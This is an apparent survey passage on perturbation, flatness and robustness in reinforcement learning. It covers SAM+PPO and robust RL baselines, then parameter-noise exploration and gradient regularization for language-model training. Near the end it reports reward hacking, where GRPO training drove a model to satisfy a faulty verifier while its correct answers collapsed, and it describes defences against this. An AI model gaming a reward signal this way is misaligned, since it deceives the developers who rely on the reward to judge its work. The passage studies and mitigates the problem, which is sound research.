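$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Suppose a walking robot's torso may weigh 80%, 100% or 120% of its design weight. A fast gait earns rewards of 5,000, 5,000 and 1,000 in these cases, while a cautious gait earns 3,500 in each. The robust objective selects the cautious gait, although the fast one earns slightly more on average.

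It is often unclear which environments belong in $\mathcal P$. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, avoid this choice by letting an adversary interfere with the agent's actions. In their probabilistic version, the adversary replaces the action with probability $\alpha$, like someone occasionally shoving a robot. In their noisy version, the robot carries out the blend $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$ of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$. This resembles a constant opposing force, such as extra weight. Lee and Yoon use a third form, in which the adversary adds a bounded shift to every action:

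$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\|\delta_t\|\le\beta}\ \mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,\,a_t+\delta_t)\Big].$$

Tessler and colleagues proved that the probabilistic version is a special case of the robust problem. An adversary that takes over with probability $\alpha$ changes the transition probabilities from $P$ to $(1-\alpha)P+\alpha P^{\bar\pi}$, where $P^{\bar\pi}$ are the transition probabilities under the adversary's policy, and it changes the rewards in the same way. The set of environments therefore contains only those that some other choice of actions could imitate, which excludes, for example, a floor so slippery that no action gives any grip.

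Tessler and colleagues tested the idea by training DDPG agents together with an adversary and then removing it. In most of the simulated robot tasks, both versions earned more reward than ordinary DDPG when the robot's mass changed or random actions interrupted it, and also when nothing changed. The probabilistic version did worse at balancing a pole. They had tuned $\alpha$ only on Hopper, and they suggest an adversary of that strength may have made balancing too hard to learn.

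### From flat weights to altered actions

Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return of a policy with weights $\theta$. Lee and Yoon call a maximum $\theta^*$ flat with radius $\mathcal E$ if every weight change of length $\mathcal E$ or less leaves the return exactly the same, and some longer change lowers it. They call a policy action-robust with radius $\Delta$ if the return stays exactly the same whenever every action shift $\delta_t$ has length $\Delta$ or less, and some larger shifts lower it.

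Their Proposition 1 states that a flat maximum with radius $\mathcal E$ gives an action-robust policy with a radius $\Delta^*$ that satisfies

$$\Delta^*\ \le\ \|D\|\,\mathcal E+O(\mathcal E^2),$$

where $D$ contains the derivatives of the policy's mean action with respect to its weights. The proof goes as follows:

1. Assume that the policy draws its action from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ and a fixed spread.
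2. A weight change $\varepsilon$ shifts the mean action by about $D\varepsilon$, so by at most about $\|D\|\,\mathcal E$.
3. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian has the same effect as adding the shift to each action drawn from it.
4. The weight change leaves the return the same, so the action shifts that it causes must do so too.

The proof covers only the action shifts that some weight change can produce, so it does not support Lee and Yoon's conclusion that the return stays the same under *every* action shift of length up to $\|D\|\,\mathcal E$. For example, suppose a car controller has a fixed steering angle and a single weight, which sets the speed. Its return may be flat in that weight even though a slight turn of the steering wheel would take the car off the road.

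A large network has weights that affect every part of the action, but a fixed change in the weights still cannot reproduce the effect of an adversary that pushes the action left on one visit to a state and right on the next. The fixed change shifts the mean action the same way on both visits.

The inequality also cannot guarantee robustness, because it gives an upper bound on the robust radius and a guarantee would need a lower bound. Even a policy with no tolerance at all ($\Delta^*=0$) satisfies it.

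A policy can have a flat reward without being robust if its actions barely respond to its weights. Suppose an agent earns 1 if its action is within 0.01 of 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A policy with $a=w$ at $w=0.5$ has a flat radius of 0.01. A policy with $a=0.001w$ at $w=500$ takes the same action but has a flat radius of 10. Both tolerate an action shift of only 0.01. In the extreme case, a policy that ignores its weights and always outputs 0.5 is perfectly flat but no more robust than the others. Dinh and colleagues raised the same rescaling objection for classifiers.

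In an appendix, Lee and Yoon discuss weight decay and other ways to keep $\|D\|$ from growing too large, and suggest that SAM also helps. But for a given flat radius, a smaller $\|D\|$ lowers the ceiling on action robustness. Training can flatten the reward by making the actions less sensitive to the weights, as in the example, without making the agent more tolerant of altered actions.

A narrower guarantee holds if the last layer adds an adjustable constant to each component of the action. Changing those constants shifts every action in the episode by the same amount, so a flat maximum with radius $\mathcal E$ protects against any *constant* shift of length up to $\mathcal E$. This protection is modest, since Lee and Yoon trained with weight changes of length 0.008 to 0.01 and tested with action noise whose standard deviation was 0.2.

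Requiring exactly the same return is also unrealistic for a neural network. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes the definitions to allow a limited loss of return, but keeps the same kind of upper bound.

Lee and Yoon offer only an informal argument for robustness to changed dynamics and rewards. They argue that a change in dynamics leads to different states, and so to different rewards, and they expect a flat maximum to be less sensitive to such differences. This is reasonable when an altered action can imitate the new dynamics. When it can't, as on the slippery floor, robustness to altered actions is little evidence of robustness to the new dynamics, so experiments are needed.

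### Adding SAM to PPO

Lee and Yoon applied SAM to PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps and estimates the advantage $\hat A_t$ of each action, meaning how much better it was than the policy's average in that state. With $q_t(\theta)$ for the new probability of the action divided by its old probability, PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min\big(q_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(q_t(\theta),\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

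The clip function limits $q_t$ to the range from $1-c$ to $1+c$. With $c=0.2$, making a good action more than 1.2 times as probable as before does not increase the objective further, which tends to keep the policy close to the one that collected the data. The loss is the negative of this objective.

SAM+PPO applies SAM's usual update to this loss, with a weight change of length $\rho$. It computes both of SAM's gradients on the same batch, so the policy with the changed weights never acts. If that policy would fall over and reach unfamiliar states, the batch doesn't include them. The method therefore flattens PPO's estimate of the return near the current policy, and this estimate may differ from the actual return.

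Lee and Yoon trained agents to cross a two-dimensional map with a narrow gap between two obstacles. PPO usually took the shortest path, close to the obstacles, while SAM+PPO avoided the gap and stayed farther from them. This fits the idea of a flat maximum, since small changes to a policy that passes close to an obstacle can cause a collision. Lee and Yoon show the paths but don't report collision rates.

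### Tests with changed actions, physics and rewards

The main experiments used HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. PPO and SAM+PPO had identical settings apart from $\rho$, and trained only in the unchanged simulator. As robust baselines, Lee and Yoon also trained RARL, which trains an adversary to disturb the agent, and RNAC, which optimizes for the worst case within a set of possible dynamics. Each result is an average over five random seeds, with 100 test episodes per evaluation.

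The table gives the average return with and without each change. Unlike in the other tests, Lee and Yoon added the reward noise during training and then tested the agents under normal conditions.

| Change | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise, 0.2 | PPO | 4,758 → 1,469 | 3,217 → 1,467 | 4,883 → 607 |
| | RNAC | 5,484 → 2,014 | 3,445 → 1,321 | 4,147 → 652 |
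| | RARL | 4,996 → 3,412 | 2,819 → 1,645 | 4,020 → 764 |
| | SAM+PPO | 6,523 → 4,949 | 3,766 → 2,312 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| Torso 20% heavier | PPO | 4,837 → 3,865 | 3,215 → 1,556 | 4,957 → 782 |
| | RNAC | 5,485 → 4,844 | 3,303 → 1,759 | 4,373 → 741 |
| | RARL | 6,561 → 6,016 | 3,136 → 3,078 | 4,393 → 4,343 |
| | SAM+PPO | 6,562 → 6,210 | 3,499 → 3,508 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
| Friction 12% lower | PPO | 4,723 → 4,774 | 3,075 → 1,580 | 4,996 → 4,756 |
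| | RNAC | 5,446 → 5,422 | 3,653 → 679 | 4,438 → 3,844 |
| | RARL | 6,560 → 6,516 | 3,136 → 2,161 | 4,426 → 2,828 |
| | SAM+PPO | 6,562 → 6,539 | 3,500 → 2,728 | 5,073 → 5,134 |
| Reward noise, 0.1 | PPO | 4,820 → 3,688 | 3,150 → 2,945 | 4,780 → 2,204 |
| | RNAC | 5,423 → 4,088 | 3,211 → 3,035 | 4,184 → 3,172 |
| | RARL | 5,620 → 4,617 | 3,124 → 2,993 | 4,388 → 3,085 |
| | SAM+PPO | 6,530 → 5,990 | 3,505 → 3,377 | 5,120 → 4,226 |

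SAM+PPO had the highest return after every change. Its return was also higher than PPO's before the change in every test, by more than a third on HalfCheetah, so some of its advantage comes from learning the task better. But better learning can't explain all of it, because SAM+PPO also kept a larger share of its return under action noise. It kept 76% on HalfCheetah, 61% on Hopper and 40% on Walker2d, compared with 31%, 46% and 12% for PPO.

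Results on two simple tasks with discrete actions support this, because both methods started with the same return. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, adding noise to the scores from which the policy computes its action probabilities reduced PPO's return from 500 to 464 and SAM+PPO's from 500 to 481.

The comparison with RARL is closer. With the heavier torso, RARL's return fell only about 1–2% on Hopper and Walker2d, so SAM+PPO's advantage there came mostly from its higher starting return. But with 30% extra weight on Hopper, RARL's return fell to 1,304, while SAM+PPO's was still 3,513. Larger changes also hurt SAM+PPO. With 24% more friction on Hopper, its return fell from 3,588 to 1,571, though the other three methods ended below 900.

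The reward-noise test measures how stable training is when rewards are noisy, not whether the agents would cope with a different reward. Noise with mean zero doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes each gradient estimate less reliable. On HalfCheetah, performance fell 8% with SAM+PPO and 23% with PPO, which suggests that SAM made training more stable under this noise.

SAM added little training time. PPO took 547 seconds to reach an average return of 3,000 on Hopper, while SAM+PPO took 590, RNAC 781 and RARL 2,411. SAM+PPO needed fewer simulator steps than PPO (365,000 compared with 430,000), which made up for much of the extra time per update.

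The paper's results call for caution, partly because its tables give no measure of variation between seeds. RARL's return on the unchanged HalfCheetah ranges from 4,996 to 6,561 across the tests, so its training may have varied a lot. The appendix is also inconsistent about $\rho$. It recommends 0.01 in one passage and reports that training became unstable at 0.05, but calls 0.05 the best value in another.

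Lee and Yoon also report that SAM helped TRPO, the older policy-gradient method that Lehman and colleagues used. But without SAM, TRPO's results for mass and friction are identical to PPO's. With SAM, the two methods' results are also nearly identical, except that TRPO's HalfCheetah returns are exactly 1,000 lower, so the TRPO results for mass and friction can't count as independent evidence.

It is also uncertain whether flatness caused the robustness. The largest curvature of the return fell from 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah and from 7,240 to 272 on Walker2d, but only from 131 to 81 on Hopper, where SAM+PPO was still far more robust to a heavier torso. Comparing one flatter method with one sharper method can't separate flatness from SAM's other effects. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) adds a reason for doubt, having found that both sharp and flat models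 could generalize perfectly on synthetic supervised learning tasks.

Even so, later work cites the link with few reservations. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), which applies SAM to language-model training, cites Lee and Yoon for the claim that flatter rewards produce more robust policies.

### Measuring distance by behaviour

One way to address the rescaling objection is to limit how much the policy's behaviour changes instead of how far its weights move. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, do this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities. For a small weight change $\varepsilon$, the limit is

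$$\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top F\varepsilon\le\delta,$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each weight affects the action probabilities. In the earlier example, add Gaussian noise of the same spread to both policies. A change of 10 in the weight of $a=0.001w$ then counts exactly as much as a change of 0.01 in the weight of $a=w$. The two policies now have the same neighbourhood, as they should.

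Mani and colleagues also calculate how the perturbation changes learning from a single action. If an action lies three standard deviations from the mean and $\rho=0.1$, a bad outcome changes the policy about 30% more than in ordinary training, and a good outcome about 24% less. The agent thus becomes more likely to avoid rare actions that ended badly. This could help explain the wide margin in Lee and Yoon's navigation task, although the calculation treats each action separately, whereas a real update perturbs the weights once for the whole batch.

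This method did consistently better than SAM with an ordinary distance limit in two navigation tasks with hazards and two running tasks, with each result averaged over five seeds. However, Mani and colleagues measured safety during training, such as how often a robot fell, and did not test the agents in a changed environment. The results support measuring distance by behaviour, but do not yet show that it makes agents more robust after deployment.

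### Learning from corrupted data

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded experience, so errors in the records can mislead it. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) corrupted 30% of the data for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. In some runs they altered only the observed states, and in others the states, actions and rewards. They added SAM to IQL, a standard offline algorithm, and to RIQL, a version built to handle corrupted data.

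| Corruption | IQL | IQL with SAM | RIQL | RIQL with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

These are averages of normalized scores over six settings, with three seeds each. SAM improved IQL in all 12 comparisons but made RIQL worse in 4 of 12, so the claim of consistent improvement is too strong. Nearly half of IQL's gain under adversarial corruption comes from one Hopper setting, where the score rose from 16.3 to 55.3 with a standard deviation of 27.9. Xu and Chen also varied $\rho$ by task and type of corruption but did not change the original algorithms' hyperparameters, which may favour SAM.

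They applied SAM only to the network that estimates the value of each state. In a trial on HalfCheetah with RIQL, this raised the average score from 26.0 to 29.0, while applying SAM to the policy alone lowered it to 22.9. Mani and colleagues found nearly the opposite for safety, where SAM helped when applied to the policy but not when applied to the value network alone. The first study dealt with corrupted records, which distort the value estimates that IQL relies on, whereas Mani and colleagues wanted the policy to avoid dangerous actions. The best place for the perturbation probably depends on where the errors arise.

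### Random actions and random simulators

Noise can also go directly into the actions. Entropy regularization encourages an agent to act unpredictably by adding $\alpha H(\pi)$ to its reward, where $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$ is the entropy of its action probabilities. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) proves that policies trained with this and similar bonuses also maximize the return under a worst-case change to the reward. According to the paper, Eysenbach and Levine published the first such result for entropy in 2019.

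The connection is easiest to see for a single decision with $n$ possible actions:

$$\sum_a\pi(a)r(a)+\alpha H(\pi)-\alpha\ln n=\min_z\sum_a\pi(a)\big[r(a)-z(a)\big],\qquad \frac1n\sum_a e^{z(a)/\alpha}\le1.$$

The left side is the entropy objective minus a constant. On the right, an adversary subtracts $z(a)$ from the reward of each action, subject to a limit on the changes. The most harmful choice is $z(a)=\alpha\ln(n\pi(a))$, which lowers the reward of actions the agent takes often and raises the reward of actions it takes rarely.

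Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, and $\alpha=1$. An agent that always takes the better action gets 1, but the adversary can reduce this to 0.31. The policy that maximizes the entropy objective takes the better action 73% of the time. It gets only 0.73 on average when nothing changes, but the adversary can't push this below 0.62.

Unlike Proposition 1, this is a real guarantee, but it covers only reward changes within that limit. It also requires the agent to keep acting randomly, so it no longer applies if a developer makes the agent always take the most probable action after training.

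A more practical reason random actions could help with changed dynamics is that an agent trained with them experiences what happens when an action goes slightly wrong, and so learns to keep away from edges and obstacles. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this kind of robustness and relates it to earlier findings that entropy regularization smooths the loss surface.

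PPO already samples its actions from a Gaussian distribution. That distribution can narrow during training, and an entropy bonus counteracts this. Lee and Yoon do not compare SAM+PPO with PPO under different entropy bonuses, or with PPO trained under the same action noise used in the test. Both comparisons would take little compute. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that PPO trained with the noise would be a strong baseline, at least when tested under that noise.

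Domain randomization varies the simulator itself. At the start of each episode, the trainer draws properties such as mass and friction from a distribution $\mathcal D$, and the agent learns to maximize

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{p\sim\mathcal D}\ \mathbb E_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Because domain randomization maximizes average reward, it can select a policy that fails badly in rare cases. If the three torso weights in the earlier example are equally likely, it selects the fast gait, which averages 3,667 but earns only 1,000 with the heavy torso.

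Tessler and colleagues point out that randomizing the dynamics requires control of a simulator, and so does RARL. SAM+PPO's main practical advantage is that it needs neither that control nor a list of possible changes. Where a good simulator exists, though, domain randomization is the natural baseline, and Lee and Yoon did not include it. A useful comparison would limit domain randomization to torso mass, then test both methods on changes in mass and in friction. Domain randomization should do well on mass, and the friction test would show whether SAM protects better against an unanticipated change.

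### Worst-case observations

Policy smoothing can certify an agent against small changes to its observations, but most methods train against an adversary and provide no guarantee. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) examined the drawbacks of such training. They compared ordinary PPO with direct worst-case training, which maximizes the return when each observation is changed in the most damaging way within a fixed limit. They also introduced a milder method, BAR-PPO.

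The main comparison uses 17 trained agents per method and reports the median one. The table gives average returns on clean observations, followed by the lowest return under any of six attacks.

| Task | PPO | Direct worst-case training | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
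| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Direct worst-case training made the agents much harder to attack but reduced their clean return by 32–72%. In theory, this loss is avoidable if no permitted alteration changes which action is best, because some policy is then optimal both with and without an attacker. That condition can fail in practice, for example when an altered image hides which side of the road an obstacle is on.

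Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of the search. The strongest adversary sharply lowers the return of every fragile policy, which leaves deep valleys of low return between the robust ones. Gradient ascent can stop at a policy that is robust but poor, because every small step away from it makes the agent easier to attack. In a two-state, two-action toy problem, about a third of the starting policies got stuck this way.

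BAR-PPO weakens the adversary by having it look for the alteration that most changes the agent's action probabilities, rather than the one that minimizes the return. The new action need not be worse. BAR-PPO also mixes in the ordinary PPO objective. Even without this addition, the weaker adversary raised the clean return by 75–156% over direct worst-case training, and also raised the worst return under attack.

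Older methods had already avoided much of the trade-off, so it is smaller than it appears in the table. In the same tests, SA-PPO, which penalizes changes in the action probabilities when observations change, had returns between 3,518 and 5,367 on clean observations. BAR-PPO's clearest advantage over SA-PPO was under attack on Walker2d, where its return was 2,699 compared with SA-PPO's 997. BAR-PPO still lost 64% of its return on Hopper in the worst case, and an attack designed against it might do more damage.

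In these tests on Hopper, random noise in the observations lowered PPO's return only from 3,081 to 2,923, while the most damaging attack lowered it to 79. This gap also matters for Lee and Yoon's results, because they define action robustness by the worst possible shift but tested it only with random noise. Their results show that SAM+PPO handles random action errors well, but an adversary that chose each shift could do far more harm.

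The strongest training perturbation was not the best choice in either study. Agents trained directly against the worst case lost a smaller share of their return under attack than BAR-PPO agents on all four tasks, but they earned so little on clean observations that their lowest return was still below BAR-PPO's. For SAM+PPO on Hopper, raising $\rho$ from 0.005 to 0.01 improved robustness, but at 0.05 and 0.1 training became unstable and the return dropped sharply. The drop may be due to the valleys that Li and colleagues describe, or to the stalling that Jacobson and colleagues found in image classifiers when SAM's perturbation was too large. Increasing the perturbation gradually helped the classifiers and would be easy to try with agents.

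## Perturbation in the reinforcement learning of language models

Researchers also perturb language models during reward-based training to explore more widely, keep training stable, prevent reward hacking, or search for better weights without computing gradients. Most of their tests measure how many problems the trained model solves, and only a few measure robustness.

### Verifiable rewards and the importance ratio

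Much of this training uses verifiable rewards, which a program can check by comparing an answer with the known solution of a maths problem or by running tests on code. In a widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes a group of $G$ answers to each question. If answer $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

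Suppose two of eight answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO makes every token in the correct answers more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

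Developers often take several gradient steps on one batch, so the model they are updating soon differs from the one that wrote the answers. GRPO corrects for this with an importance ratio. For token $y_{i,t}$ of answer $i$ to question $x$, the ratio is

$$q_{i,t}(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}.$$

If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the token gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, because the current model would generate it 1.5 times as often. GRPO uses this ratio in the same clipped objective as PPO. Exploration methods perturb the model that generates the answers, whose probabilities belong in the denominator, while one stability method perturbs the model whose probabilities are in the numerator.

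### Exploring with noisy weights

Developers usually get more varied answers by raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities. A temperature of 2 changes the probabilities of two tokens from 90% and 10% to 75% and 25%. No temperature can make the second token more probable than the first, but changing the weights can, as *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* points out.

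Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, adapted the parameter noise that Plappert and colleagues had used for control. Each iteration of their method, PSN-GRPO, has four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the weights $\theta$, giving $\tilde\theta$.
2. Let the noisy model write the answers, keeping the noise fixed throughout.
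3. Score the answers and compute the advantages as usual.
4. Update the clean weights, multiplying each token's term in the objective by a truncated ratio:

$$w_t=\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\tilde\theta}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})},\ C\right).$$

If the clean model gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the noisy model gives it 0.01, the untruncated ratio is 30, and this token could dominate the update. With $C=2$, its weight is capped at 2. Truncation biases the gradient somewhat but makes it much less erratic. As in DQN and DDPG with parameter noise, the update trains the clean weights, so the noise is used only for exploration.

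Bai and colleagues also tried two ways of adjusting $\sigma$ during training. The first applies Plappert and colleagues' rule after each batch to the divergence between the noisy and clean models. The adjustment comes one batch late, so a batch of hard problems can set the noise for a batch of easy ones.

The second scheduler sets the noise before the main answers are written:

1. The clean model writes two trial answers to each question.
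2. A separate embedding model measures how similar the two are in meaning.
3. The scheduler measures the clean model's certainty by how far its token probabilities are from uniform, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1.
4. It adds the average similarity and certainty for the batch. If the sum is at least as high as its past average, it raises $\sigma$, and otherwise it lowers it.

For example, a similarity of 0.9 and a certainty of 0.7 add up to 1.6. If the past average is 1.4, the model seems overconfident in one approach, so the scheduler adds more noise. The trial answers slow training by about 8% compared with fixed noise. Unlike the first scheduler, this one does not measure how far the noise moves the model, so it would not respond if the network became more sensitive to noise.

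The table gives averages over maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Pass@$k$ is the estimated percentage of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct.

| Training | Pass@2 | Pass@4 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.7 | 48.7 | 74.7 |
| Fixed noise, $\sigma=0.004$ | 43.6 | 50.0 | 77.1 |
| First scheduler | 42.5 | 48.7 | 75.1 |
| Second scheduler | 44.1 | 50.6 | 79.5 |

The second scheduler raised pass@256 by nearly five points but pass@2 by less than one and a half. With fixed noise, adding the truncated ratio raised pass@256 from 74.3%, about the same as GRPO, to 76.9%. A larger $\sigma$ of 0.006 improved pass@256 further but lowered pass@1, so the best noise level depends on how many answers the user can sample.

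A model can score highly on pass@256 through rare successes. Bai and colleagues estimate it from 300 answers per problem, and one correct answer is enough to score 85% on that problem. Two of their benchmarks come from AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a more varied model could gain points through lucky guesses. They looked for problems that the noise-trained model solved but the original model never did in 300 attempts. With help from Gemini, they judged that the successful solutions typically took approaches absent from the original model's answers. This makes luck a less likely explanation for those cases, but ordinary GRPO training might also have produced some of these approaches.

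They also argue that weight noise helps most with long reasoning, because it keeps an answer consistent while temperature adds randomness at every token. The evidence for a link with length is thin. On AIME 2024, where answers averaged about 2,000 tokens, PSN-GRPO beat the best training temperature by 8.9 points at pass@256. On AIME 2025, where they averaged about 1,000 tokens, it led by 0.6 points. Its lead was larger on OlympiadBench, even though answers there were slightly shorter. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the 8.9-point gap amounts to fewer than three problems.

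Bai and colleagues added Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models for the conference version, and they claim robust performance on science and coding questions. This is transfer to other subjects rather than robustness to damaged questions.

Using several noisy models may work better than using one. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, by Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, describes PSN-GRPO as a variant of its simplest method, which draws one set of noisy weights per update. Its best method, C3PO, divides the 16 answers to each question among four noisy models and compares all 16 rewards together. This makes the answers more varied, so fewer questions have answers that all get the same reward. Both methods learn how much noise to add to each weight, and add less where the estimated curvature is high.

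On two models with 7 billion parameters, GRPO's average maths scores were 43.0% and 45.4%. The single-draw method scored 42.7% and 46.2%, while C3PO scored 44.0% and 46.9% using the same number of answers. These scores are for a single attempt, so users can benefit without checking hundreds of answers. The standard errors of about 0.4 to 0.5 points reflect variation between answers, not between training runs, so they may understate the uncertainty.

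Rounding can also supply the noise. QeRL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, quantizes the model to make reinforcement learning more efficient. Bai and colleagues report that its rounding noise unexpectedly improved exploration. They regard this as a side effect and note that Huang and colleagues did not systematically study how much noise to use or where to put it.

### Covering differences between training and inference software

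Reinforcement learning systems often generate answers with software built for speed and compute gradients with different software. The two can give slightly different probabilities for the same weights because they round numbers and group calculations differently. The importance ratio then differs from 1 even before the first update.

Small errors compound over a long answer because the ratio for the whole answer is the product of its token ratios. If the token ratios have independent errors of about 1%, the ratio for 4,000 tokens is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9. Rare tokens can cause larger errors, since a token with a probability of 0.0001 in one program and 0.001 in the other has a ratio of 10 or 0.1.

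Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, try to make training tolerate these differences. Their method, ALP, writes answers without noise. During the update, it adds Gaussian noise to the hidden states entering each layer, separately for each token, and learns how strong the noise should be. The ratio becomes

$$q^{\text{ALP}}_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\theta,\sigma}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t},\,\delta_{i,t})}{\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})},$$

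where $\delta_{i,t}$ is the noise and $\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{old}}$ gives the probabilities from the software that wrote the answers. A single ratio thus covers both the age of the answers and the mismatch between the programs.

The theory treats the mismatch as a small random shift $\zeta$ in the hidden states. It bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noise-averaged training model and the model that wrote the answers by

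$$-\ln\alpha+\frac{C\,d\,\mathbb E\|\zeta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the size of the perturbed input, $C$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ is at most 1 and falls if the noise distorts the model's own probabilities. Stronger noise lowers the second term but may raise the first. The bound becomes infinite as $\sigma$ approaches zero, even though the actual divergence can be small there. It therefore does not prove that noise is better than no noise, and the case for ALP depends on its experiments.

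The table gives average accuracy in percent on five maths benchmarks, with 32 answers per problem. Bypass uses a single ratio, as ALP does, but adds no noise. MIS keeps two ratios and ignores tokens whose mismatch is too large. "Per token" and "whole answer" describe how each method computes its ratio.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B using Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.77 | 66.24 | 46.57 |
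| Bypass, whole answer | 34.82 | 64.12 | 46.66 |
| MIS, per token | 36.41 | 65.33 | 48.74 |
| ALP, per token | 37.87 | – | 49.62 |
| ALP, whole answer | 36.83 | 67.52 | 50.53 |

The comparison with Bypass is the best guide to what the noise adds. Among the whole-answer versions, ALP leads Bypass by 2.0, 3.4 and 3.9 points, which is more than its lead over GRPO in the first two cases. However, Ye and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, and which version of ALP does better depends on the setting. On the smallest model, nearly half of the per-token version's total gain over GRPO comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

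The training curves support the claim about stability more directly. On the smallest model, GRPO's reward collapsed late in training, while its gradients and the divergence between the two programs rose sharply. ALP remained stable throughout. In the Python experiment, noise in all 28 layers gave an average of 50.5%, but noise in only five or six layers gave 48.3% to 48.7%, no better than MIS. Noise in a few layers may be too weak in total, or noise may need to cover the whole network because the mismatch arises throughout it.

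This form of robustness protects training from numerical errors but may not help the finished model answer misspelt questions. Developers can also reduce the mismatch by using higher precision or making the two programs agree bit for bit. Ye and colleagues consider exact agreement inefficient and hard to maintain, but their comparison includes no run with the mismatch removed. Such a run would show how much of ALP's benefit comes from compensating for the mismatch.

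### Gradient regularization against reward hacking

Reinforcement learning can make a language model less accurate when the checker accepts some wrong answers. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of answers that a faulty checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. These changes took only 320 sampled answers per run, and the same pattern appeared in all five runs.

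The usual defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. This can prevent learning as well as hacking. In coding experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a stronger KL penalty suppressed hacking but left accuracy within three points of the untrained model's.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, penalizes the length of the gradient instead. The model can then move far from its starting point, provided that it reaches a place where the proxy reward is flat. Let $L$ be the negative of the expected proxy reward. The method computes the gradient $g=\nabla L(\theta)$, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes a second gradient $g'=\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon g)$.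 The update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left[g+\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{g'-g}{\varepsilon}\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction $(g'-g)/\varepsilon$ estimates how quickly the gradient changes. If the gradient is 1 in two places but the curvature is 10 in one and 1 in the other, the fraction is 10 in the first and 1 in the second, so the penalty pushes harder against the sharp slope. When $\gamma=2\varepsilon$, the first gradient cancels and only $g'$ remains, as in SAM.

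Both gradients use the same answers, so the penalty adds little time. In one set of maths experiments, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and the penalty lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, which made the whole step about 1% longer.

### From flatness to an accurate reward

The argument for why this should reduce hacking has three parts.

1. Penalizing the gradient leads training towards weights where the proxy reward is flat.
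2. Flatness in the weights makes the proxy reward less sensitive to small changes in the action. This part extends Lee and Yoon's result.
3. If the *true* reward changes only gradually, two similar answers should have similar true rewards. When the proxy gives them very different rewards, it must be wrong about at least one of them.

For the second part, suppose that the expected proxy reward falls by at most $\hat L$ when the average action shifts by up to $\Delta$. If the policy adds Gaussian noise $Z$ to its average action and the slope of the proxy reward changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, the slope at the average action is at most

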